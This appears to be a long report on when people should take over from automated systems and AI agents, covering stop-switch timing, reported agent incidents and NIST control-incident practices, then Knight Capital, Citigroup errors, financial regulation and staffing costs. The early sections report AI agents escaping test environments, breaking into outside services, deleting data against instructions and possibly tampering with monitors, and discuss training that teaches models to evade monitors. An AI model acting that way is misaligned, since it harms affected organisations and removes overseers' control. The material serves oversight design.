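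OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest delay between a decision to stop a job and the end of its output. When raising and judging an alert takes an hour, that delay is about 1% of the total, so further gains have to come from detecting trouble earlier and deciding faster. But an agent deleted the PocketOS database in just over a quarter of those 35 seconds. Cutting off a model's output also may not stop a program that the agent has already left running on somebody else's computer.

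Other companies should think before copying the part that blocks everything when the service fails. A research job can wait, but an agent that controls deliveries or answers emergency calls might leave people worse off if it suddenly stopped. Before installing such a switch, a company that runs this kind of agent needs a fallback that doesn't depend on it, such as a staffed phone line.

### Incidents that come to light months later

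Some incidents involving agents end long before anyone can take over. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists several. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, though OpenAI may have known about the breach earlier. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

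By then the person who responds has no agent to stop. They have to find out what it did, which records it reached and whether it left anything behind, but someone may have deleted the logs they need. A company that keeps access logs for 30 days would have had no logs to check in any of these cases. The article recommends keeping logs long enough to investigate such cases, and storing them in the system the agent acted on, where the agent can't alter them.

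The delays also limit what a company can learn from its own record. If OpenAI had counted its incidents in June, it would have missed those it discovered later. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Similarly, an owner who estimates an agent's failure rate from last month's known failures will tend to underestimate it and set the agent's limits too loosely.

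### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while organisations train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for it. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. All of these can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident but did not become one.

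An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. That word decides many cases:

| Case | Is it a control incident? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave their test environment and break into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Yue's agent deletes emails after she told it not to act | Probably, if the deletions count as significant |
| An attacker takes over a procurement agent and approves payments | No, because the attacker directed the agent |
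| The payments agent copies the wrong supplier's account number | No, because this is a mistake within its permitted work |

The break-in that responders found on 5 July at OpenAI's internal service would also qualify, although it harmed nobody outside the company. If these definitions had existed then, OpenAI would have had a reason to treat the break-in as a control failure as well as a software security flaw.

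TechRadar's article criticises the definition for excluding attackers' instructions, since prompt injection is a common danger for the agents that businesses use. The agencies have a reason for the distinction, because an agent that departs from its task by itself needs different repairs from one that an attacker has tricked. But the person on duty usually can't tell which has happened, so the trigger for taking over should depend on what the agent does, whatever the cause. If an agent starts copying customer records to an unknown address, the person should stop it at once and leave the classification to the investigation.

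Under the practices, operators should be able to stop affected agents automatically. They should also pause similar agents and check them for the same failure. They should keep the model, its logs and records of the actions the system refused. People should verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from outside the family that caused the incident, since a related model might share the fault or overlook it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or is tampered with, as well as for the agents' own actions.

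Before a restart, operators should check that the monitors, logs and stopping mechanisms work, and that senior leaders accept the remaining risk. They should also show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A replay is useful, but it only tests for a repeat of the same incident. OpenAI's rebuilt service might well have passed one in July, because the agents got out through a different flaw. Having other agents attack the new controls, as OpenAI did before its October restart, tests for other flaws too.

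If an incident happens during training, the repair can do harm. A company that simply penalises every escape its monitor catches may teach the model to escape in ways the monitor misses. The agencies therefore ask for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect later.

The practices are mainly for AI developers, though they may also apply to companies that only use agents. They aren't binding, but The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions, so a bank or payments company could also be judged against them.

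### Who should act first

The times and percentages for isolating a server come from the invented example, so a company should replace them with its own.

| Condition | Who acts first | When a person takes over |
|---|---|---|
| A defender's agent has strong evidence of an attack, and isolation is cheap to undo | The agent isolates the server | Within 12 minutes, to review the decision and reconnect the server if it was wrong |
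| A wrong isolation is expensive, and a person can decide in two minutes | A person, if the chance of a wrong isolation is above 10% | Before the isolation |
| A wrong isolation is expensive, and a person needs 20 minutes | The agent, unless the chance of a wrong isolation is above 46% | Before the isolation if the chance is above 46%, otherwise straight after it |
| Nearly all alarms of this kind are false | The agent gathers evidence but isolates nothing | Before any isolation |
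| The agent reaches its hourly limit on isolations | The system blocks further isolations | At once, since the attack is either widespread or fake |
| An agent leaves its permitted scope, for whatever reason | An automatic stop outside the agent's control | At once, to revoke access and check similar agents |
| An alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical boundary, but nobody is sure | The person on call investigates | After 30 minutes at most, by pausing the agent |
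| A monitor fails, or an agent may have tampered with it | An automatic pause | Before the agent restarts, to check the monitor and the unmonitored actions |
| Another organisation reports harm from an agent | Whoever receives the report preserves the logs | At once if the agent is still running; otherwise a person leads the investigation and tells those affected |

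## Taking over in regulated financial processing

Banks and brokers automated payments and trades long before AI agents existed, and people still handle the cases that the software can't finish. So the industry has had costly failures where nobody stopped a faulty system in time, and others where people made the mistake by hand. Financial firms have less freedom than most companies to decide when a person steps in, because some laws require that someone be able to stop a system and others require that a person make the decision.

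### Where cases fall out to people

When a customer sends a payment, the bank's software checks the format and the balance, compares the names with sanctions lists, looks for signs of fraud, chooses a route and updates the accounts. Another program later compares the bank's own ledgers with one another and with other banks' records. Most payments go through these steps without human involvement. A payment is sent to a person if a field is wrong, a name resembles one on a sanctions list, the amount exceeds a limit or the records don't match.

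At Citigroup's London trading arm, a trader enters an order into a system that compares it with preset limits. The system cancels the order if it breaks a hard limit, but only shows a warning, which the trader can override, if it breaks a soft one. An algorithm then splits the order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges over minutes or hours. If the price moves too far in the meantime, the algorithm suspends the order and a monitoring desk decides whether to release it.

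Money-laundering alerts leave more time for review. Software flags a pattern, such as repeated cash deposits just below the amount that a bank must report. An analyst compares the pattern with what the bank knows about the customer, then closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who may report the customer to the authorities. American banks generally have 30 days to file such a report. A wrongly closed alert looks the same as a correctly closed one, so staff may never discover the mistake.

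AI agents have begun to do some of this work. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior official at FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists six types of agent that its member firms are starting to explore. They include agents that run routine fraud checks, review trading and money-laundering alerts, carry out business processes across several systems, and devise and execute trades. He describes the industry as moving from discussion to early use, but doesn't say how many firms have started using agents. The *GenAI* chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists summarising documents and extracting information from them as the most common use of generative AI among these firms. Most firms therefore seem to have more experience using AI to read documents than to move money, and the best evidence on stopping a runaway system comes from older software.

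### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million because its systems ran a program it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened.

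Knight's order router sent large "parent" orders to the market as smaller "child" orders. An old function called Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old program. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, so nobody noticed. Any order that reached the eighth server with that setting would start Power Peg, which nobody had tested in its current environment and which had no means of detecting when to stop.

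Knight could have caught this before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. At $80 an hour, half an hour of a technician's time on them would have cost $40.

After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received 212 parent orders and kept sending child orders for each, however many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold short $3.15 billion in others.

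Senior staff saw a large position building in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in less than a second, which was too fast for any person to act but not for an automatic block.

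Knight's technology staff then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This would have been reasonable for most faulty updates, since the latest change is the first thing to suspect. But those seven servers also still had Power Peg on them, so removing the new code made them start running it, as the eighth already was.

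Knight's staff tried to establish the cause before stopping new actions, which is the wrong order for a takeover. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for responding to such an incident and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without that guidance, anyone who disconnected the system would have had to answer personally for the lost business if the alarm was false.

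Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders too. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it restarted its tests in July 2026. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

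### Stop first, then investigate

The takeover threshold for a single case compares a fixed loss with the cost of stepping in. At Knight the loss grew every minute, so the decision also depended on how long the fault would run. Let r be the loss per minute, m the number of minutes the fault would continue, c the cost of a needless stop and p the probability that the fault is real. Letting the system run costs p × r × m on average. Stopping it costs (1 − p) × c. Stopping is cheaper when

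p × r × m > (1 − p) × c

Collecting the terms in p gives

p > c / (c + rm)

Suppose a fault would lose $1 million a minute for 30 more minutes, and a needless stop costs $200,000 (invented figures). Stopping the system then has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of a fault is above 0.2/30.2, or about 0.7%. Someone who is 99% sure that nothing is wrong should still stop it, because the remaining 1% is above that threshold.

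It is tempting to look into the problem for a few minutes first. Suppose the investigation takes t minutes and always gives the right answer. It costs p × r × t on average, because the loss keeps growing while people investigate if the fault is real. Investigating first is therefore better than stopping at once only if

t < (1 − p) × c / (p × r)

| Chance that the fault is real | Longest investigation worth doing before a stop |
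|---|---|
| 1% | 20 minutes |
| 5% | 4 minutes |
| 10% | 1.8 minutes |
| 50% | 12 seconds |

Real investigations don't always give the right answer, so these times are generous. With a 10% chance of a real fault, a person would have to notice the alert, understand it and decide in under two minutes, which few people can do reliably. The system should therefore stop automatically before a person steps in. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, and at that rate ten minutes of diagnosis cost as much as 500 needless stops at $200,000 each.

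Firms can afford many false alarms, though they worry that automatic stops will keep interrupting good business. If 99 of every 100 stops are needless, those 99 cost $19.8 million and the real one saves $30 million. The firm should still try to reduce c, for example by stopping one router or one type of order instead of the whole trading floor. It should also calculate c for different times of day, because stopping a payroll system just before the bank's deadline may leave thousands of people without their wages, while stopping it in the morning may delay nothing.

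The rule leads to a different decision when the money can't leave yet. During the 60-minute wait for repaired payments, a person can hold the queue and investigate first without losing anything.

Stopping the system also leaves decisions for a person to make. If an automatic block had disconnected Knight's router after a minute, the firm would still have held unwanted shares whose prices were moving, and some customers' orders would have been incomplete. Somebody would have had to decide how quickly to sell the shares and how to fill those orders. The person should also decide when to restart, because a system that reconnects itself after a stop could repeat the fault.

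### What went wrong by hand at Citigroup

When a system stops, people have to do its work, often with tools they seldom use. This has gone wrong at Citigroup in some well-documented cases.

Gandel and Franklin's *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (2025) describes the kind of manual repair a payments agent might hand to a person. In March 2024 a sanctions check blocked four payments totalling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't. A second official checked the entry and missed the mistake. The next day the bank credited the customer with $81 trillion.

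A third employee spotted a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes later, and the bank reversed the entry within hours. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said its controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. That is plausible because the sum was close to the annual output of the world economy. A wrong credit of $28,000 would have been much harder to spot. According to an internal report seen by Gandel and Franklin, the bank had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023. Nobody can calculate an error rate from those counts without knowing how many payments people entered by hand.

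In August 2020, Citigroup, which handled a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $8 million in interest. It instead sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan. According to the trial court's 2021 decision, the loan software required staff to fill in three fields to keep the principal inside the bank, and they filled in only one. Three people approved the payment, all believing that one field was enough.

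Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and in 2021 the trial judge ruled that they could. An appeal court reversed this in September 2022. Law360's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) quotes the court as reasoning that the loan wasn't yet due and that such a surprising repayment should have made the lenders suspect a mistake. Reversing the payment took 28 months in all, ending that December when Citigroup settled with all ten remaining lenders, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020) case listing.

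Both cases also show why a second approver adds less protection than people expect. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two people misses a wrong amount 10% of the time. Both would miss it 1% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 5% of the time if the second person repeated half of the first person's misses because both were looking at the same confusing screen. The second person should start from the customer's original instruction rather than that screen. Anyone who compared the $81 trillion entry with an instruction to pay $280 would have seen the error, and a simple automatic check would have flagged it.

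### Seven hundred and eleven warnings

Citigroup's trading error of 2 May 2022 involved warnings as well as manual entry. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, reconstructs the error almost minute by minute and is the main source for what follows.

On a bank holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but a tool for building such orders wasn't working. The trader entered the order directly and typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, which created an order for $444 billion. A data feed was also down, so one field on the screen calculated the value with a price of −1 and showed −58,000,000. The trader saw the expected number in that field and continued.

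A window then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click. The last window showed the correct total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| After the hard limits cancelled 58 orders | $196 billion |
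| After the trader overrode the warnings and confirmed | $196 billion |
| After the trading system rejected seven more orders | $189 billion |
| Still free to trade after automatic suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The automatic limits removed most of the order, while the two steps that relied on the trader's attention removed none of it. The algorithm also helped by spreading the sales over the day. But the limits were weaker than they should have been. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of such orders since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. Nobody had added one in London, where that limit alone would have cancelled the whole order. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and never reviewed it.

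The staff who monitored trades for such errors missed this one. At 8:48, eight minutes before the order, the team that monitored internal trades went off duty and passed the work to a desk that normally monitored outside clients' trades. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't pass them on. Its staff were phoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why European shares had suddenly fallen. Another monitoring team sent an email about the orders 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled them. When nobody answered, it waited four hours before following up.

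The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07, on a separate screen that showed the desk's total exposure, and cancelled the order at 9:10 after several attempts. Citigroup lost $48 million. If the losses built up at an even rate, the three and a half minutes between noticing and cancelling cost about $12 million, so a stop button that worked the first time would have been valuable. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's regulator of banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

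These cases are a good argument for keeping hard limits in force after a takeover. A company may set a $5,000 limit on its payments agent but give the person who takes over a login with no limit. That person is working under pressure on an unfamiliar screen and may mistype an amount. The limits should apply to both the agent and the person, with a separate approval for the rare payment that has to exceed them.

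People should still be involved. A person noticed both the $81 trillion credit and the 2022 order by looking at a total instead of the transaction itself. People did badly when they had to approve one more screen, and better when they could see that the overall result made no sense.

### Being able to step in and having to decide

The law on human intervention contains two duties that firms often confuse. A duty to be able to intervene requires a working way to stop the agent and someone with the authority and skill to use it, even if they never need to. A duty to decide requires a person to consider an individual case. A firm that has people decide every case when it only needs to be able to intervene will pay them to approve thousands of harmless actions. If a firm only provides a way to stop the agent when the law requires a person to decide, it may let the agent refuse loans without anyone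 looking at the applications.

| Rule | Applies from | What it requires | Must a person decide the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule (15c3-5) | July 2011 | Automatic limits on orders before they reach the market | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Human intervention in certain fully automated decisions about individuals | Yes, at least when the individual asks |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | January 2025 | Detecting, containing and reporting failures of computer systems | No |
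| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 for credit scoring | People who can understand, override and stop the system | Not for financial uses |
| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Article 76 | July 2027 | Meaningful human intervention in certain automated decisions about customers | Yes |

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders above preset credit and capital limits, as well as orders that look wrong or duplicated. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight had limits and staff watching a screen, but the SEC found that this wasn't enough because the screen couldn't block orders. The rule therefore requires an automatic block even when a person is monitoring orders.

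European rules on algorithmic trading require a "kill function" that lets a firm immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. British rules require firms to prevent their systems from sending erroneous orders, and Citigroup breached these rules in 2022. None of the European or British rules requires a person to approve each trade, which would be impossible when an algorithm trades many times a second.

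Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closer to requiring that a person make the decision. It gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The law's own example is the refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or another law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the individual can still put their side, contest the result and demand that a person intervene. Britain has since loosened its version of the rule.

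European data protection authorities say that a person reviewing a decision under Article 22 must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data, so a firm can't comply by having somebody just click "approve". In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 protects only individuals, so it doesn't cover a payment between two companies, though it probably covers an agent that freezes somebody's only bank account because of a fraud alert.

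Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Their builders must design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for their own tendency to trust the system too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. The system must halt in a safe state, so a button that leaves a payment half finished may not be enough. In finance, the high-risk systems are mainly those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. An agent that repairs company payments would normally not be high-risk either.

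These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the financial uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A bank that uses AI to score applicants today still has to comply with Article 22.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers AI agents as part of a financial firm's computer systems, though it doesn't mention them by name. Firms must be able to detect unusual activity, contain the damage and restore service. They must send a first report of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning about it. Someone therefore has to establish quickly what an agent did, so the handover record is useful to the regulator as well as the next shift. Firms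 also need an exit plan for outside suppliers that support critical functions. A bank whose payments depend on one company's model should know who will do the work when that model is unavailable.

Under EU anti-money-laundering rules that apply from July 2027, banks may use AI to help decide whether to accept or drop a customer, but a person must intervene meaningfully in that decision. An agent that reviews alerts could gather the evidence and recommend closing an account, but a person would have to examine the evidence before the bank closed the account.

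### What regulators say about agents

Guidance specific to AI agents is newer and mostly not binding. The most recent comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report on the FSB's final recommendations, reports that firms should define the conditions under which an agent must get human approval. The amount of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. These recommendations resemble a design envelope with triggers, although the FSB leaves firms to set the numbers.

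The FSB also dropped an earlier recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents reason differently from people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. Some lawyers still find the comparison useful. *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, by Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, argues that firms should adapt the controls they use for staff, and separate what an agent can technically access from what it has authority to do. It adds that FINRA and the federal bank supervisors increasingly expect firms to address unauthorised actions by agents and poor supervision of them.

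Limits on authority and periodic tests work for agents as they do for staff. But a good record on ordinary payments is weaker evidence of how an agent will handle a strange one. A manager who has watched an employee handle ordinary payments well for a year can usually trust them to ask when something is strange, whereas agents often fill a gap with an assumption.

FINRA has not created new rules for AI agents. Its existing supervision rule requires each broker to have a supervisory system suited to its business, whatever technology it uses. For agents, FINRA only suggests questions for firms to consider, such as where to put a person in the process, how to record what an agent does and how to restrict its actions. Ignoring these questions would not in itself break a rule, but a broker that did so would have trouble defending its supervision after a loss.

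Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* summarises a more practical classification from the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global association of market regulators. It has four levels of human involvement: a person may use the AI's output as they see fit, the system may act only if a person approves, it may act unless a person objects, or it may act with no person involved. The third level suits a payment that is held for an hour before it is sent. It would not work for Knight's router, because nobody can object to millions of orders in time.

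Britain relies mainly on general rules. The FCA said in 2025 that it didn't plan special rules for AI, and the general ones are broad enough that in 2024 it fined Citigroup partly for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents, and it expects oversight to match the risk. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework in January 2026, in which it asks organisations to define checkpoints where a person must approve an agent's action, particularly an irreversible one.

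None of this guidance specifies how likely a failure must be before a person takes over, so a firm has to calculate that itself and be able to show how it did so. It could have an analyst review a random sample of the alerts an agent has closed, without seeing the agent's conclusions. If the analyst finds no mistakes in 300 alerts, the firm can claim that the agent is wrong on fewer than about 1% of the alerts it closes. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a missed case costs and how much analyst time each alert takes.

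### Conditions for taking over

| Condition | What happens first | When a person takes over |
|---|---|---|
| A payment has an error of a type on which the agent passed its tests | The agent repairs it within its limits | After two failed attempts |
| A name resembles one on a sanctions list | The system holds the payment | Before the payment leaves |
| A cleared payment is stuck and needs manual entry | The system compares the entry with the original instruction and blocks any difference | At once, if the person has practised on that screen |
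| A system sends more orders than it received, or passes its capital limit | An automatic stop disconnects it | Straight after the stop, to deal with the positions and approve any restart |
| An unexplained error appears before the market opens | The system stays disconnected | Before the opening |
| An order by a person or an agent exceeds a hard limit | The system cancels the whole order | Before anyone enters it again, starting from the client's request |
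| The usual monitoring team goes off duty | Alerts go to a named replacement who has confirmed the handover | At once, if an alert goes unanswered |
| An agent closes money-laundering alerts | An analyst reviews a random sample | For every alert of that type, if the sample shows too many mistakes |
| An agent recommends dropping a customer | The agent gathers the evidence | Before the decision |
| An individual contests an automated refusal of credit | The firm gives the reviewer the full application | On request, with authority to change the result |

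## What the labour costs and when it pays

The takeover threshold includes only the extra labour and delay of a single takeover. Over a year, a company also pays for the hours people spend on standby when no agent needs them, which can cost far more than the takeovers. It also bears the cost of delays to other work and of the practice people need to stay competent. Figures in the examples below are invented unless a source is given, and all labour costs $80 an hour.

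### What an hour costs and how long a case takes

For an American security analyst, $80 an hour is a realistic labour cost. Their median wage was $129,180 a year in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or about $62 for each of 2,080 paid hours. The other $18 has to cover payroll taxes, benefits and equipment. The median wage for these analysts is well above the average across all American jobs, which was $69,770 according to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

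Bank staff who investigate suspicious transactions may cost less. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, estimated in 2020 that financial institutions spend 5.4 million hours and $206 million a year investigating cases and filing suspicious activity reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN to Update Methodology for Calculating Regulatory Burden of SARs* (2020). That is about $38 an hour.

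The time a case takes is harder to estimate because it depends on which steps one counts. FinCEN had traditionally allowed one hour per report, which covered only producing the report, filing it and storing a copy (Sidley, 2020). In 2020 FinCEN proposed a new estimate without changing what banks had to report. Banks still think the official figure is far too low. SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, which summarises a letter from several trade groups, compares FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours per report with 21.41 hours in a survey of banks. At $80 an hour, a report costs $158 by the first figure and $1,713 by the second.

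The trade groups want regulators to take the burden more seriously, so they have an interest in a high number. The survey may also include time that banks spent on alerts that never led to a report. But a company pricing takeovers could easily repeat FinCEN's original mistake by timing only the repair. It should time the whole job, from the alert until the person returns to their other work.

### One year of cases

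Suppose an agent handles 200,000 cases a year and 1% of them fall outside the conditions it was designed for, so a person has to take over 2,000 cases. At 45 minutes each, these takeovers require 1,500 hours of work and cost $120,000.

If a case can leave the envelope at any hour and can't wait, somebody has to be on duty all the time. Staffing one seat round the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs $700,800 and requires about five people if each works 220 eight-hour shifts. That sum includes the $120,000, since the person in the seat does the takeovers, and the other $580,800 pays for time spent waiting.

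Left alone, the agent would cause a loss in 5% of these 2,000 cases. A person causes one in 0.5%. The seat therefore reduces the number of losses from 100 to 10, and it pays for itself if the average loss is more than

$700,800 / 90 ≈ $7,800

In general, if S is the yearly cost of the cover, n the number of takeovers, and q and h the failure rates of the agent and the person, the cover pays when

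L > S / (n × (q − h))

Somebody who looked only at the $120,000 would have put the break-even loss at about $1,300.

| What changes | Losses avoided | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | $7,800 |
| 50,000 cases a year instead of 200,000 | 22.5 | $31,100 |
| The agent fails in 20% of the 2,000 cases | 390 | $1,800 |
| The agent fails in 1% of them | 10 | $70,100 |
| The person fails in 2.5% | 50 | $14,000 |
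| Labour costs $38 an hour | 90 | $3,700 |
| A takeover takes 1.98 hours | 90 | $7,800 |
| A takeover takes 21.41 hours | 90 | $38,100 |

If a case takes nearly two hours instead of 45 minutes, nothing changes, because the person in the seat has time to spare. At 21.41 hours per case, the work would fill almost five seats. The failure rates matter most and are the figures a company is least likely to know.

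A better agent makes the seat harder to justify. If only 0.1% of cases left the envelope, the seat would prevent nine losses a year, and each loss would have to cost about $78,000 for the seat to break even. The company would then do better to share the seat or find a way for cases to wait.

Once the company has paid for the seat, though, it should use the seat freely. A takeover by someone who is already there and idle adds almost no labour cost, so the threshold for a single case falls nearly to h. The company shouldn't charge each takeover $350 (the cost of the seat divided by 2,000), because that could make takeovers look too expensive and leave the person idle.

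The person could also do other work while waiting. If that work is worth half their normal output, the standby cost falls from $580,800 to $290,400. But each takeover then interrupts the other work, and if getting back into it takes 15 minutes, 2,000 interruptions cost $40,000. The net cost is about $450,000 and the break-even loss about $5,000, provided the person still responds as quickly.

### Losses that are rare, very large or simultaneous

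Very different risks can produce an average loss of $7,800. Suppose 999 losses in 1,000 are $500 each and the other is $10 million. The average is then about $10,500, so the seat is worth paying for.

In most years, the seat will look like a waste of money to whoever reviews the budget. Without it, the agent would cause 100 losses a year, with only about a 10% chance that at least one would be a $10 million loss. So in about nine years out of ten, the company spends $700,800 on the seat and avoids about $45,000 in small losses. A manager who judges the seat by last year's results will probably cancel it.

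The company can't settle the matter from its own records either. If the large loss were one in 2,000 instead of one in 1,000, the average would be $5,500 and the seat would cost more than it saved. To know which rate is right, the company would have to tell whether it suffers such a loss about once in ten years or once in twenty. A loss as large as Knight Capital's $460 million would cover the cost of the seat for over 650 years, but nobody knows how likely such a loss is. Capping the loss with a limit on amounts is usually cheaper than staffing a seat to guard against it.

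When many cases arrive together, one person avoids fewer losses because they can't handle every case in time. On average, the 2,000 takeovers arrive more than four hours apart. But suppose half of them arrive in five bursts of 200, perhaps because a bank changes its file format, and each case must be dealt with within eight hours. The person can finish only ten cases from each burst in time. Over the year, they handle 1,050 cases in time and avoid 47 losses instead of 90, which raises the break-even loss to about $14,800.

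Handling a whole burst takes 19 people. Keeping 18 more seats staffed round the clock would cost $12.6 million a year and avoid 43 more losses, or about $295,000 per loss avoided. Calling in 18 people for five eight-hour days costs only $57,600 in working time, but paying each of them $5 an hour to stay reachable all year adds $788,000. Fixing the common cause is often cheapest. If all 200 cases failed because of the same new format, a person who works that out may not need to repair each one by hand.

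### People standing by for robotaxis

Driverless taxi companies already pay people on a large scale to stand by for machines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for about 43 vehicles. The fleet gave over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride accounted for at most about 1.8 minutes of a person's time on duty. At $80 an hour, that would be $2.35 a ride and $49 million a year. The true cost is probably lower, since about half of the staff work in the Philippines.

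Remote staff mostly answer queries from a car that stays in control and may reject their answers, so their work is closer to approval than takeover. Takeovers happen when somebody has to go out and move the car. Tesla is a partial exception. It told Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff can drive a vehicle themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

The ratio doesn't show how busy these people are, and it counts the whole fleet, including vehicles that are parked or charging. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can tell whether one person for 43 vehicles is more than enough or barely enough.

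The companies' letters, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, give more detail about what goes into a staffing plan. Waymo forecasts requests by city, time of day and expected mileage. It says that requests grow more slowly than miles because the software keeps improving, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before a person answers. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now. These shares don't show how much the total fell, but they suggest that staff trained mainly for last year's problems may be poorly prepared for current ones.

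The letters also show that breaks add to the cost of staffing a seat. May Mobility's remote staff take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch, which leaves 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work in a shift that the company counts as 7 hours and 45 minutes. If someone else covers every break, one round-the-clock seat needs about 3.5 such shifts a day. In the example above, that would raise the cost of the seat from $700,800 to about $785,000 and the number of people from five to nearly six. Skipping the breaks would lower the staffing cost, but people who watch for long periods become less vigilant.

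Even rested and trained staff make mistakes. Markey's report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm before crossing. Waymo (2026) described what happened next in a filing to California's utilities regulator.

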